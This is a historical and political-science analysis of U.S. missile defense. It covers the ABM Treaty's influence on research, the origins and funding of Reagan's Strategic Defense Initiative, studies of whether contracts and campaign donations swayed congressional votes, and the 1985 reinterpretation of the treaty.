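The treaty allowed only one site and a hundred interceptors, so a designer who wanted to protect more territory had to make each interceptor reach farther. Baucom calls these limits "a veritable fountainhead of innovative energy" for the Army. Planners first extended the reach of interceptors into space, then considered stationing weapons there that might destroy a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released its warheads and decoys.

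Article V forbade the parties to develop or test orbiting weapons, yet the treaty's ceilings made them more attractive to study. Research on ground-based defenses also extended to systems the treaty might prohibit. In 1976 the Army hired McDonnell Douglas to study a low-altitude defense for the MX, a new long-range missile. If the Air Force decided to move the MX around to hide it, the defense would have to move too, and the treaty banned mobile systems.

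The treaty was only one reason for the laser research. The Pentagon had begun paying for research on lasers against missiles in 1961, eleven years before the treaty, and progress in the 1970s encouraged further work. The Air Force shot down a drone aircraft with a laser in 1973, and the Army did the same at Redstone Arsenal, next to Huntsville, in 1976. By 1980 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for the Pentagon's riskier research, had separate projects for a five-megawatt laser, a four-meter-wide mirror to focus it and a device to aim it. DARPA spent $48.8 million on high-energy lasers in fiscal 1980 and $69.1 million the next year. Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's secretary of defense, told the services to emphasize lasers in space.

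### Whether contractors brought about SDI

The best case for a contractor's influence begins with Maxwell Hunter, a senior engineer at Lockheed. He had worked on the design of Nike-Zeus, and in 1966 he led a Lockheed group that studied missile defense in case the government became interested again. His later advocacy of space lasers won the company a series of military studies. On October 31, 1977, he finished a paper arguing that lasers in orbit could end the long dominance of offensive missiles. He estimated that twenty-one armed satellites would be enough if their lasers had a range of 5,000 kilometers, but that about 400 would be needed at 1,000 kilometers.

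Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator from Wyoming, got the paper through a member of his staff. In November 1978 he visited Huntsville and learned about the Army's work on computers, interceptors and lasers. Officials there also told him that the government was restricting development to stay within the treaty, and that parts of the Army and the Air Force opposed missile defense because they were committed to other weapons.

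Wallop then asked the heads of several aerospace companies to help him brief other senators. They refused for fear of offending officials elsewhere in the government. Under pressure from Wallop's staff, they eventually let Hunter assemble a team of volunteers, on condition that the members spoke as private citizens. The other members came from TRW (lasers), Perkin-Elmer (optics) and the Draper Laboratory (guidance). Hunter described the briefings in weekly activity reports, so the distinction between citizen and employee was not strict.

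In late 1979 the team told ten senators that eighteen laser satellites costing about $10 billion could protect American missile silos from the largest Soviet missiles. Pentagon officials were so annoyed that they pressed companies with laser contracts to keep the team out of Washington. The next year Wallop tried to add $160 million for space lasers and lost the vote 39 to 51.

This episode shows that industry had an indirect influence. Hunter could describe a laser defense in detail because he had spent three decades on military and space projects, many of them paid for by the government, and Wallop could not get such knowledge elsewhere. Pierson's review of policy feedback describes how officials come to depend in this way on the people a policy has trained. The episode is poor evidence for a campaign by industry, however, because a weapons contractor has one important customer and these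 companies were unwilling to bypass it.

Reagan's interest was older than these briefings. In 1967, as governor of California, he visited the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory at the invitation of the physicist Edward Teller and heard about its work on warheads for the Spartan interceptor. By 1976 he disliked deterring war by threatening retaliation, which he compared to two men holding cocked guns to each other's heads. In July 1979 he toured the command post in Colorado that tracks attacks on North America and asked what could be done to stop an incoming missile. The commander told him nothing could be done. Reagan's adviser Martin Anderson soon drafted a campaign memorandum that recommended a missile defense, arguing in part that it would be more popular than a large increase in offensive weapons.

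Reagan's advisers kept missile defense from becoming a central issue in the 1980 campaign, and he did little about it in his first two years in office. The failure of the MX changed that. The government had considered more than thirty ways of basing the missile to survive a Soviet attack, and none had satisfied Congress. In 1982 Robert McFarlane, the deputy national security adviser, concluded that the country could no longer compete with the Soviet Union in large land-based missiles. He also wanted a response to the popular nuclear freeze movement and something to trade in arms talks. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, took a similar view of the MX and also worried that Catholic bishops were questioning the morality of deterrence. At a lunch on January 20, 1983, Teller assured Watkins that the national laboratories could make missile defense feasible within twenty years.

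On February 11 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Reagan that they favored exploring missile defense, and each agreed when Reagan asked them in turn. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger opposed the idea but thought the president should hear it. Reagan announced the program on March 23.

The chiefs unanimously supported work on missile defenses, so the usual story that Reagan imposed SDI on reluctant armed services is only partly right. No service had asked for SDI or stated a military requirement for a shield over the whole country, and after Reagan's speech many officers worried that it would take money from weapons they could have sooner. The chiefs had also endorsed something more modest than the goal Reagan announced six weeks after their briefing, which was to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." Their briefing drew on Watkins's proposal to put a small number of MX missiles in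 existing silos and start work on defenses as the basis for a long-term change of strategy.

Much of Baucom's account comes from interviews he conducted four or more years later, and the participants disagreed about who had coordinated with whom. Still, a company did not have the leading role in any version. The decision came from Reagan's convictions and from officials looking for a way out of the MX dispute. Contractors and laboratories had supplied reasons to think the technology might be ready, but some of those reasons were poor. The X-ray laser that Teller promoted to Watkins drew its power from a nuclear explosion and never became a weapon.

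### The money after 1983

A panel under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, laid out a research plan and recommended spending $26 billion over five years. The table shows Defense Department funding for missile defense in millions of dollars. The Department of Energy, which ran the nuclear weapons laboratories, spent another $120 million to $317 million a year.

| Fiscal year | Planned before SDI | SDIO plan of 1985 | Provided by Congress |
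|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 991 | 991 | 991 |
| 1985 | 1,527 | 1,397 | 1,397 |
| 1986 | 1,802 | 3,722 | 2,759 |
| 1987 | 2,181 | 4,908 | 3,213 |
| 1988 | 2,699 | 6,165 | 3,610 |
| 1989 | 2,982 | 7,300 | 3,821 |
| **Total** | **12,182** | **24,483** | **15,791** |

Congress gave SDI much less than requested, but the annual budget still nearly quadrupled. The first column shows that before Reagan's speech, the Pentagon already expected to triple its spending on missile defense by 1989. Over the six years, Congress provided only about 30 percent more than that earlier plan called for. Congress might well have cut the earlier plan too, so Reagan's effect on spending was probably larger than 30 percent.

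Consumer prices roughly tripled between 1972 and 1989, so SDI's 1989 budget could buy slightly less than the $1.4 billion of 1972, when the Army was building Safeguard. But SDI spent its money on research and had nothing to deploy. Its budget was about $3.6 billion in 1990, $2.9 billion in 1991, $4.1 billion in 1992 and $3.8 billion in 1993.

### How SDIO awarded contracts

Weinberger created SDIO in April 1984 and had its director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, report to him personally. The office planned the research and divided the money among five subjects, including sensors, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and interceptors that destroy by collision. It left most of the contracting to the services and other Pentagon agencies. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), a fact sheet that Congress's auditors prepared for two senators, gives the division of the program's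 $1,397 million for fiscal 1985. The Army had the largest share, $512 million, which it managed through the Strategic Defense Command and the missile defense office in Huntsville. The Air Force had $345 million, DARPA $213 million, the Defense Nuclear Agency $85 million and the Navy $76 million. SDIO kept $166 million.

A year later the Air Force's share had risen to $934 million, slightly more than the Army's $916 million. This may have mattered more politically than the total, because a second and richer service now had offices and careers that depended on missile defense.

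The agencies received money faster than they could use it. By the end of February 1985, five months into the fiscal year, SDI had spent only 2.5 percent of its appropriation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Program's Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation*. Critics unfairly compared this with the 48 percent that Pentagon research programs usually spend in their full first year. The law also allowed two years to commit the funds, and the agencies had committed nearly all of them by December. Still, the slow start fits a program that began with a presidential decision better than one that contractors had been waiting to carry out.

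GAO could classify 915 contracts for fiscal 1985, worth $959 million. Large companies held three-quarters of that money, small companies 8 percent, Department of Energy laboratories 6.6 percent, universities 1.9 percent, and other nonprofit organizations 8.1 percent. Universities mattered more than their share suggests, because SDIO wanted academic support and set up an office for innovative research partly to get it. That office's budget rose from $28 million to $111 million in a year. But about 6,500 professors and graduate students signed a pledge to refuse SDI money, an example of the opposition that Pierson says a new policy can provoke.

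Of the 383 contracts that SDIO's records listed as competitive, the agencies awarded two on price and the rest on the merits of the design. Among contracts whose award method GAO could determine, the agencies had awarded 44 percent of the money without competition, though the records were incomplete and SDIO officials warned that the ratio might change. GAO also reviewed 25 noncompetitive contracts from the Army's command. For 20 of them, the command said that only one source could do the work.

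An agency that wants a particular firm has every reason to write that no other firm is capable, so the statement does not prove it. If the justifications were honest, though, they show the kind of lock-in Pierson describes, because a firm that had worked on infrared homing since the 1970s knew things that the agency would have to pay a newcomer to learn.

### Which states and firms received the work

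Opponents of SDI most often quoted figures from the Council on Economic Priorities, a private research group in New York. It counted prime contracts for fiscal 1983 and 1984 and found that 90 percent went to four states: California with 45 percent, Washington with 22, Texas with 13 and Alabama with 10. Ten firms received 87 percent. The Los Angeles Times reported that Boeing led with 22.4 percent, followed by Lockheed, McDonnell Douglas, Teledyne, LTV, Rockwell, TRW, Hughes, Avco and Litton. Paul Warnke, formerly Carter's arms control negotiator, wrote in a foreword that SDI had become a "great pork barrel in the sky." The council also objected that the Pentagon was paying firms to judge whether a missile defense was feasible when they would profit from building one.

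The council was a critic of SDI and later urged Congress to cut the program's budget to about $2 billion. Its count left out subcontracts, through which a prime contractor passes work to firms in other states, so the work was almost certainly spread more widely than the count showed. Washington state's share is so close to Boeing's that it probably reflects that one company. Fiscal 1983 was half over when Reagan gave his speech, and SDIO did not exist until the middle of fiscal 1984, so the council was largely measuring where missile defense and space weapons work was already being done.

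McDonnell Douglas is the only major Safeguard contractor on the list. Western Electric, which had held the prime contract, is absent, and so are Raytheon, General Electric and Martin Marietta, although some of them may have had smaller contracts or worked under other firms. More of the Safeguard firms would probably appear if companies had kept missile defense alive through the lean years to profit later. The continuity came from the Army's office, the test range and the engineers, some of whom, like Hunter, had changed employers.

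Contracts remained concentrated in a few states. A later study by the council, described in the Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars' May Harm Economy, Research Group Says*, found that five states received 85 percent of the major contracts from 1983 to 1986. California received 42.6 percent, although its residents paid only 11.8 percent of federal income tax. Abrahamson replied that SDI took up a quarter of one percent of the federal budget. This was true but did not address the complaint, because even a small part of the federal budget can be a large sum for a town.

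Huntsville, Alabama, is the best example of a contracting base sustained by this research. Almost half of the companies that depended heavily on SDI research money were there, close to the Army's command. Sparta, a firm with SDI contracts, increased its sales nearly seventeenfold between 1981 and 1985. For the largest contractors, SDI was a minor line of business. It made up less than a tenth of one percent of sales at General Motors, which owned Hughes. The people with the most to lose from cancellation were therefore mostly engineers at small specialized firms. These firms employed few production workers and had little political weight outside northern Alabama and a few other places. This evidence doesn't show whether the firms' representatives voted accordingly or whether campaign donations made a difference.

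By 1986, SDI's supporters in Congress feared that opponents would let a research-only program continue on a modest budget until the public lost interest, so they pressed for something the Pentagon could deploy soon. SDIO moved money from lasers toward interceptors. The shift made production contracts a nearer prospect, but it moved the program away from Reagan's original aim, since early interceptors could stop only a fraction of a Soviet attack.

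### What survived in 1993

SDI outlasted Reagan's presidency by four years, but its goal changed. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush abandoned the idea of a shield against a full Soviet attack in favor of protection against a limited or accidental strike. On May 13, 1993, Clinton's secretary of defense, Les Aspin, announced that the Star Wars era was over. He renamed SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and put it under the Pentagon's chief of acquisition, so its director no longer reported directly to the secretary. Defense against shorter-range missiles would come first, a national defense second and advanced technology last. The administration planned to spend about $18 billion from 1995 to 1999, two-thirds of it on theater missile defense.

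The cuts fell mainly on weapons in space, and the work that survived was broadly what the treaty permitted. The administration ended Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to put large numbers of small interceptors into orbit. The X-ray laser program had already ended. Ground-based interceptors that destroy by collision, the Army's command in Huntsville and the range at Kwajalein all survived.

The treaty may have contributed to this by letting the Army show results. Lockheed's interceptor hit a target over the Pacific in 1984, and a successor hit another in January 1991, but nobody could fully test an orbital weapon without breaching the treaty as the Senate had understood it in 1972. The Soviet Union's collapse and Iraq's short-range missile attacks on Israel and Saudi Arabia in the 1991 Gulf War were at least as important. The attacks gave theater defense an urgent purpose and brought it public attention.

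Contractors could now expect production orders. In 1992 the Army had chosen Lockheed to develop THAAD, a ground-based interceptor against shorter-range missiles. The Army ran the project from Huntsville, where its missile defense office expected to put a major new system into production for the first time since Safeguard.

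## Whether contracts and donations explain votes in Congress

Political scientists call the claim that local contracts win legislators' votes the parochial hypothesis. If it holds for missile defense, legislators from places with a lot of the work should have supported the program more often than colleagues with similar views from places with none. A fair test therefore has to measure each legislator's general outlook as well as the local money. The location of contracts is not enough evidence by itself. Both Alabama senators voted to deploy Safeguard in 1969, for example, but Alabama elected conservatives, who might have voted the same way if the Army had run the program from another state.

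### The Senate from 1968 to 1970

Bernstein and Anthony (1974), in *The ABM Issue in the Senate, 1968–1970*, compared three explanations for senators' positions: ideology, party loyalty, and the economic benefit that a senator's state could expect. They combined each year's roll calls (six from 1968, five from 1969 and three from 1970) into a scale. This works when votes run from easy to hard, so that a senator who supports the system on a hard vote also supports it on every easier one. A senator's position on the scale then summarizes that senator's votes for the year. The votes fitted this pattern almost perfectly, and in 1969 senators' positions on the scale alone reproduced 99 percent of the individual votes.

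Ideology explained these positions, while party and state benefit did not, and the influence of ideology became clearer each year. The most persuasive evidence is that virtually all the senators who changed sides had started with a position that did not fit their general ideology and moved into line with it. Virtually all the senators whose position already fitted their ideology kept it. A state's factories and laboratories change little in two years, so they cannot easily explain these changes. The change of president may explain some of them. Bernstein and Anthony quote the political scientist Barbara Hinckley, who observed that Democrats in Congress could express dovish views more openly once a Republican was in the White House.

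The period suits the test because Congress still had many conservative Southern Democrats and liberal Northern Republicans, so researchers could separate ideology from party, which later became very difficult. But the economic benefits were only potential, since the Army had barely begun to build anything, and senators may have had a poor idea of what their states would gain. Bernstein and Anthony also warned that economic incentives probably mattered more in the House, which they had not studied.

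James Clotfelter, another political scientist, compared senators' votes on eleven defense questions in 1969 with military spending in their states. Byers (2006) summarizes his results in *In Defense of Homeland, Pork, or Ideology?*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Oregon. Contracts had the weakest relationship with the votes, and it was not statistically significant, but the relationship with the number of Defense Department employees was. This makes some sense, because a base or an arsenal usually employs far more voters than a laboratory does. But Clotfelter's simple correlations did not control for ideology, and many large bases were in the South, where senators tended to favor military spending anyway.

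### Votes after the parties had divided

By the 1990s missile defense had become a Republican cause. *The Phantom Menace* (Jarvis 2001), a working paper from the University of California, Berkeley, covered 764 House members and 150 senators who served during the decade. Jarvis gave each member one score for floor votes on missile defense and another for publicly signing on to bills about it as a cosponsor. Jarvis counted a House district as having a stake if it received more than $100 million in missile defense money or was within commuting distance of a missile defense plant. For the Senate, the states with a stake were Alabama, California, Georgia, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Utah and Washington. Jarvis measured ideology by ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that scores legislators on twenty votes a year. The study also included donations from defense companies'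 political action committees (PACs), the funds through which companies give to campaigns.

The table shows how much each factor changed a legislator's score when Jarvis held the others constant. A value of 1 would be the full distance from the least supportive score to the most supportive. An asterisk marks estimates that are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Factor | House votes | House cosponsorship | Senate votes | Senate cosponsorship |
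|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, not Democrat | 0.50* | −0.04 | 0.57* | 0.19* |
| Most liberal, not most conservative | −0.28* | −0.08 | −0.21* | −0.18* |
| Large missile defense work in district or state | 0.02 | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Most defense donations in the chamber, not none | 0.09 | 0.52* | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Seat on Armed Services | 0.09* | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.08* |

Local work made no detectable difference to anything Jarvis measured, but the estimates are not very precise. The margin of error on the Senate votes includes effects as large as 15 percent of the scale, partly because only 14 senators at a time came from states with a stake. The results are consistent with contracts having a modest influence, though not one as large as party's.

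Any effect of contracts on floor votes would have to be among Democrats, because nearly every Republican voted for missile defense nearly every time. When Jarvis analyzed Senate Democrats separately, those from states with a stake scored 12 points higher on a 100-point scale, but with only 58 senators, the margin of error was about 20 points.

The exception in the table is the link between donations and cosponsorship in the House. It is large, but there are reasons to be careful with it. All the factors together explained only about 4 percent of the variation in House cosponsorship. Party made no difference to House cosponsorship, which is odd, since only two Republicans in either chamber cosponsored any bill that might have impeded missile defense. The donation figures came from the Center for Responsive Politics, a campaign finance watchdog, which counted gifts from companies with both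 military and civilian business as defense money only when the recipient sat on an Armed Services or Appropriations committee. The donation figures therefore partly reflect committee seats, and Jarvis seems to have controlled for seats on Armed Services but not Appropriations.

Annual budgets are stronger evidence that party explains votes. In the six budget years from 1990 to 1995, a Democratic Congress authorized less than 90 percent of what Presidents Bush and Clinton requested for missile defense. After Republicans won both chambers, Congress authorized more than 110 percent of the request in four of the next five years, though the contractors' locations had hardly changed. The exception was fiscal 1999, when Congress cut about $294 million from THAAD, the Army's new interceptor, after it failed more flight tests. Lockheed Martin and the members of Congress from Huntsville did not prevent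 the cut.

Byers examined three Senate votes from June 2004, two years after the United States left the ABM Treaty. Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, proposed to forbid deploying ground-based interceptors until realistic tests confirmed their abilities. The Senate rejected this 42 to 57. John Warner, a Virginia Republican, then won a vote on looser language about testing, and Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, failed to hold back money until the Pentagon reported on its tests. Byers compared the votes of all 100 senators with their state's defense contracts, its missile defense contracts, the military's share of its population, their membership of the Armed Services Committee, and an ideology score based on their whole voting record.

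Ideology mattered on all three votes, but contracts had no clear effect on any of them. On the Boxer amendment, a seat on Armed Services raised the chance of voting against the restriction by about 21 percentage points. (Byers misread the coefficient and reported 0.2 percent.) The result for contracts is again imprecise. An extra $364 million in missile defense contracts, a typical difference between states, would have added about one percentage point to the chance of a favorable vote, give or take 23. The three votes came within days of each other, and the second and third were largely partisan replies to the first, so they provide less evidence than three separate disputes would.

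Seven Democrats broke with their party on the Boxer amendment. Three of them came from states with above-median missile defense awards, about as many as chance would produce, and four of the seven sat on the Armed Services Committee. Byers thought that the senators who broke with their parties might reveal an influence of contracts that the statistics had missed, because several of the Democrats came from above-median states. But the list behind this argument put two senators, Ben Nighthorse Campbell of Colorado and John Breaux of Louisiana, in the wrong party.

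One of the seven was Ben Nelson of Nebraska, whose state was below the median. But Nebraska had another kind of stake. *Tangled Web 2005* (Hartung, Berrigan and colleagues, 2005) points out that the U.S. Strategic Command, which has its headquarters there, was taking over the management of missile defense. The report, written for the World Policy Institute, is hostile to missile defense, but it identifies a real fault in the statistical work, since a researcher who counts only contracts will treat a state with a large military headquarters as if it had no stake.

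### What an ideology score can hide

*Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* acknowledges that most research treats ideology as the main influence on votes, but argues that this research defines economic interest too narrowly. These studies usually count what constituents earn from supplying military goods and services, but leave out their stake in the broader goals of security policy. A state that exports heavily to East Asia, for example, may have a stake in American commitments there even if it builds no weapons.

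Controlling for ideology scores can also hide the effect of contracts. If a town depends on Army contracts and therefore elects a representative who favors a strong defense on every question, a regression will attribute that representative's votes for missile defense to ideology. The contracts will seem to have had no effect, even though they helped decide the election. This could matter in a place like Huntsville, where the Army has been a major employer since the 1950s. It is less likely to explain votes in the country as a whole, because most legislators who supported missile defense came from places that did little of the work.

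Constituents can also influence a legislator when no contract is at stake. Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, found that opinion in House districts affected votes on the 1981 defense budget, at the start of the Reagan buildup. A representative who votes for missile defense because local voters fear the Soviet Union is responding to their desire for protection rather than for jobs.

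### The donation figures

Critics of missile defense have relied more on campaign donation figures than on regressions. The Council on Economic Priorities, the New York research group that had counted SDI contracts, also examined federal election records. It found that 19 PACs set up by SDI contractors had given $6 million to members of Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SDI Firms Swell Election Coffers* (1986). Lockheed gave the most, $586,941 in the three years to March 1986, followed by Rockwell with $457,625 and General Dynamics with $452,264. House members who received money voted for higher SDI funding 77 percent of the time. Senators who received it supported the program 86 percent of the time on three attempts to cut it in 1984 and 1985.

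These percentages mean little without the figure for legislators who received nothing, which the newspaper did not give. If senators without contractor money had opposed the cuts 80 percent of the time, for instance, the donations could account for at most six points of the 86. The newspaper also reported that the committees had aimed their money at the legislators most closely associated with the program's future, and many of those legislators would probably have supported SDI anyway.

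Even so, much of the $6 million may have had nothing to do with SDI. General Dynamics, the third-largest donor, was not among the ten largest SDI contractors in the council's count, while Boeing, which headed that list, was not among the top three donors. These companies also sold the government submarines, aircraft and much else. Bob Packwood of Oregon received more than any other senator, $46,000 in fifteen months. He chaired the Finance Committee, which writes tax law, and Congress was rewriting the tax code in 1985 and 1986.

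Other recipients were more closely connected to the program. Dan Quayle of Indiana, who received $43,700, chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on defense acquisitions, and William Dickinson of Alabama, who received $32,750, was the administration's chief advocate for SDI in the House. Les Aspin, the chairman of House Armed Services, received $25,600 and backed SDI at the time, but seven years later, as secretary of defense, he announced the end of the Star Wars era.

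Hartung and colleagues counted more than $4.1 million in donations from the leading missile defense contractors to 30 members of Congress in the election cycles from 2001 to 2006, an average of about $137,000 each. The 30 were the members who had received the most, and the great majority sat on the committees that write the defense budget. Some had shown no special support for missile defense. Carl Levin of Michigan was among the top 15 recipients in the Senate, although he was a leading critic of the program's cost and wanted stricter tests. He was also the senior Democrat on Armed Services, and General Dynamics had a large tank plant in his state. Hartung and colleagues suggest that contractors give to such members to keep access to them and their staffs.

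Contractors' donations are tiny beside their contracts. Mother Jones' *The Force is with her* (1996) reported that contractors' PACs had given House members nearly $3 million in 1995 and that Congress had provided more than $75 billion for military hardware and research. That is more than $25,000 of spending for every dollar donated. The magazine meant these figures as an accusation, but if donations bought weapons programs at that price, companies would have had every reason to give far more than they did. The sums are more consistent with donations buying something modest, such as a meeting with the right staff member.

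### Curt Weldon and the direction of cause

Representative Curt Weldon, a Pennsylvania Republican, does not fit the parochial hypothesis well. He founded the Congressional Missile Defense Caucus and wrote the amendment that created a commission on foreign missile threats under Donald Rumsfeld, yet Hartung and colleagues found no major missile defense work in his district. They did find that Huntsville, Alabama, was the third-largest geographic source of donations to his latest re-election campaign. Twelve missile defense contractors contributed to him between 2001 and 2006. Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and SAIC each gave more than $19,000, and small contributors such as Sparta gave $2,000.

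Local jobs cannot explain Weldon's enthusiasm for missile defense, because his district did not need the program. The donations in the report began in 2001, three years after the Rumsfeld commission finished its work, so they cannot explain his earlier support unless he expected them. Earlier donations might have influenced him, but showing that would require knowing his views on missile defense before he received the first one. The simpler explanation is that firms in Huntsville looked for a powerful ally in Congress and found one who already agreed with them.

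Donations may lead a legislator to support a program, or causation may be reversed, with the legislator's support attracting the donations. In both cases, supporters receive more money. A committee seat can produce the same pattern even if neither influences the other, since companies give to Armed Services Committee members, and legislators who favor military programs ask to join the committee. Jarvis acknowledged that the link between donations and cosponsorship could run either way.

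Even if the money followed Weldon's convictions, it could still have mattered. It could help a sympathetic member stay in office or make it worthwhile to spend more staff time on the subject. Jarvis took the second idea from a 1990 study by Richard Hall and Frank Wayman, who found that moneyed interests could mobilize legislators already inclined to agree with them. If donations increase members' effort without changing their votes, that would explain why donations in the House correlated with cosponsorship but not with floor votes. The pattern would look the same, though, if companies were rewarding members who had sponsored their bills.

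The record of John Murtha, a Pennsylvania Democrat, is just as hard to interpret. In 2000 he supported Clinton's decision to postpone deployment, and he worried about decoys and a new arms race. Over the following years he received more than $318,000 from missile defense contractors and helped bring some of the work to his district. The money may have changed his position, but the companies would have had reason to give to him whatever he thought about missile defense, because he was a senior member of the Appropriations Committee known for bringing home contracts of all kinds.

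Five members of Alabama's delegation supported missile defense, represented people who worked on it, and received a total of $139,387 from one Huntsville firm, Collazo Enterprises. Any one of these facts might explain their votes, so the Alabama case does not settle the question either.

Researchers could better test the effect of donations by studying legislators who have announced their retirement. These legislators no longer need campaign money, so their votes should start to change if donations had been influencing them. Researchers could also follow individual members over time to see whether their votes changed after the donations they received did. Economists who have tried such methods on other legislation disagree about the results. None of the studies of missile defense votes described here used these methods.

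### What happens before the roll call

Recorded floor votes come late in the budget process, and legislators know that opponents can use them against them. A member who wants to help a local contractor has quieter ways to do so. Jarvis, who had worked in the House, described "wish lists" that members submit to the Armed Services Committee, with separate headings for district, state and national interests. Terry Everett, an Alabama Republican, publicized his part in adding $47 million for THAAD to the House defense bill for fiscal 2005. Lockheed Martin did some of the THAAD work in his district. The full House may never vote separately on an increase like this, which is one line in a very large bill. If it did, most members would have voted with their party, and the vote would not have distinguished Everett's effort from other members' support.

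Committees also decide which choices reach the floor. In one debate of the 1980s, the Senate defeated several proposals to reduce SDI, but its Armed Services Committee had already cut about $1 billion from the request, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rejects ‘Star Wars’ Cuts*. William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, pointed out that even his amendment would have let every part of the research grow, some by as much as a third. Senators who voted with Proxmire would appear in the statistics as opponents of SDI and those who voted against him as firm supporters, although both groups were prepared to spend more on it than the year before.

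Parochial motives might therefore be stronger in committee than on the floor. The evidence is mixed. *The Senate Armed Services Committee and defense budget making* measured how strongly each of the committee's members supported additional military spending from 1971 to 1989. Conservatives, Republicans and members of the president's party were more supportive, but the study found no effect from defense spending in a member's state. This counts against the idea that senators used the committee to serve local interests out of public view, though an overall rating could easily miss a senator who was moderate on the total budget but fought hard for one program.

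Investors seem to have expected a senior senator to help defense contractors in his state. Henry Jackson of Washington, who had defended Safeguard in 1969, was the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee when he died unexpectedly in September 1983. A 1990 study by the economist Brian Roberts, which Levitt and Poterba describe, found that shares in defense contractors based in Jackson's home state fell after his death. Shareholders had money at risk, so the fall is good evidence of what they expected, but it doesn't show that they were right. Levitt and Poterba found no important connection between the seniority of a state's delegation and its share of federal money.

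Statistical averages are also a poor guide to the few members who care intensely about an issue. Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming did more for space lasers than dozens of senators who merely voted for them, and the same was true of Weldon and national missile defense. Neither had a large local stake. Their careers suggest that conviction is at least as likely as a contract to motivate such effort, but a regression gives each of them the same weight as a colleague who voted as the party asked and did nothing more.

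The donation studies also leave out most of the contractors' political spending. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Boeing, SAIC and General Dynamics spent $30.2 million on lobbying in 2000 alone, more than twice the $13.1 million they gave to campaigns in the 2001–2006 cycles. According to Hartung and colleagues, corporations also gave more than $2.1 million between 1988 and 1998 to the Center for Security Policy, a think tank that campaigned for missile defense.

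A small influence could have decided a vote when the Senate was closely divided. On September 22, 1987, Bennett Johnston of Louisiana proposed limiting SDI to $3.7 billion for the next fiscal year. Voteview records that the motion to set his amendment aside passed only because Vice President George Bush broke a tie. In September 1991 the Senate voted 50 to 49 to block a package of cuts to SDI and two other weapons, according to Voteview's *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 207*. If a contract or a donation had moved a single senator on either day, none of the statistical studies could have detected it. Although Johnston's amendment failed, Congress eventually gave the Defense Department about $3.6 billion for missile defense for fiscal 1988, slightly less than he had proposed.

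## How the Reagan administration reread the treaty to allow SDI tests

In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the ABM Treaty had always allowed the United States to develop lasers and other new missile defenses for use in space and to test them there. For years American officials had told Congress that the treaty forbade this. The administration made this change, its most direct challenge to the treaty, without proposing an amendment, giving notice of withdrawal or asking Congress for a vote.

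### The words in dispute

The dispute arose from three short passages. Article II defines an ABM system by its purpose, "to counter strategic ballistic missiles" or their parts in flight. The definition continues, after a comma, with the words "currently consisting of" and a list of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V bans developing, testing or deploying space-based and other mobile "ABM systems or components."

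Agreed Statement D is one of seven statements that the heads of the two delegations initialed on the day the treaty was signed. It deals with ABM systems "based on other physical principles," which officials called exotic. The usual examples were lasers and particle beams. If either country created exotic components "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars, the two governments would discuss limits on them and have to agree on an amendment before either could deploy them. The statement opens by giving its purpose, which is to ensure that both sides keep "the obligation not to deploy" ABM systems except as Article III allows, and it does not mention testing.

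Under the narrow reading, anything built to stop strategic missiles is an ABM system, and the list in Article II merely records what such systems contained in 1972. The ban in Article V therefore covers exotic weapons too. Agreed Statement D applies only to fixed sites on land, which Article V does not cover. Article III let each side keep some interceptors, launchers and radars at those sites, and the statement prevents either side from installing lasers there instead.

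The broad reading treats the list of components as part of the definition of an ABM system. An ABM system is then one that stops strategic missiles with interceptors, launchers and radars, so Article V covers only those. On this reading, Agreed Statement D is the treaty's only provision on exotic weapons. Because it restricts only their deployment, both countries may develop and test them anywhere.

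### A laser in orbit

Suppose the United States puts a laser into orbit and fires it at a rising missile. Under the narrow reading, the laser is an ABM system because its purpose is to destroy strategic missiles, and it is space-based, so Article V forbids the test. The violation would begin before the launch, once engineers took a prototype out of the laboratory for field testing. Under the broad reading, Article V does not apply because the laser is not an interceptor, a launcher or a radar. The United States could build and test it without limit, and would need Soviet agreement only to deploy it.

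The readings give the same answers for most other weapons:

| Weapon | Testing, narrow reading | Testing, broad reading | Deployment, either reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser in orbit | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Laser at a fixed site on land | Allowed at agreed ranges | Allowed | Banned |
| Interceptor missile in orbit | Banned | Banned | Banned |

The space weapon that SDIO could hope to deploy soonest was a small rocket that would find a Soviet missile by its heat and collide with it. Some supporters of SDI argued that the rocket used "other physical principles" because it had no nuclear warhead and didn't need radar guidance. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser who had helped negotiate the treaty and who accepted the broad reading, disagreed because engineers already understood the principles behind such a rocket in 1972. The Pentagon then suggested that one exotic component made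 a whole system exotic, including its conventional parts. Nitze rejected that too, because anyone could then evade the treaty by adding a single laser.

In May 1987 Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, listed a still looser interpretation under which the parties could deploy exotic systems as well as test them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. He did not adopt it. De Tar (1988), in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*, nevertheless attributed this position to supporters of the reinterpretation in general, which makes them seem more extreme than most were.

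### From October 3 to October 14, 1985

On October 3, 1985, the treaty's thirteenth anniversary, six former secretaries of defense from both parties urged Washington and Moscow to avoid actions that would undermine it. The next day, a committee of senior officials met privately under Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, to discuss a study by Sofaer that supported the broad reading. According to *SDI and the ABM Treaty* (Irish 1986), the committee adopted that reading. But Nitze left the meeting believing it had made no final decision, and he wrote a memorandum advising the administration to consult Congress and the allies before committing itself publicly.

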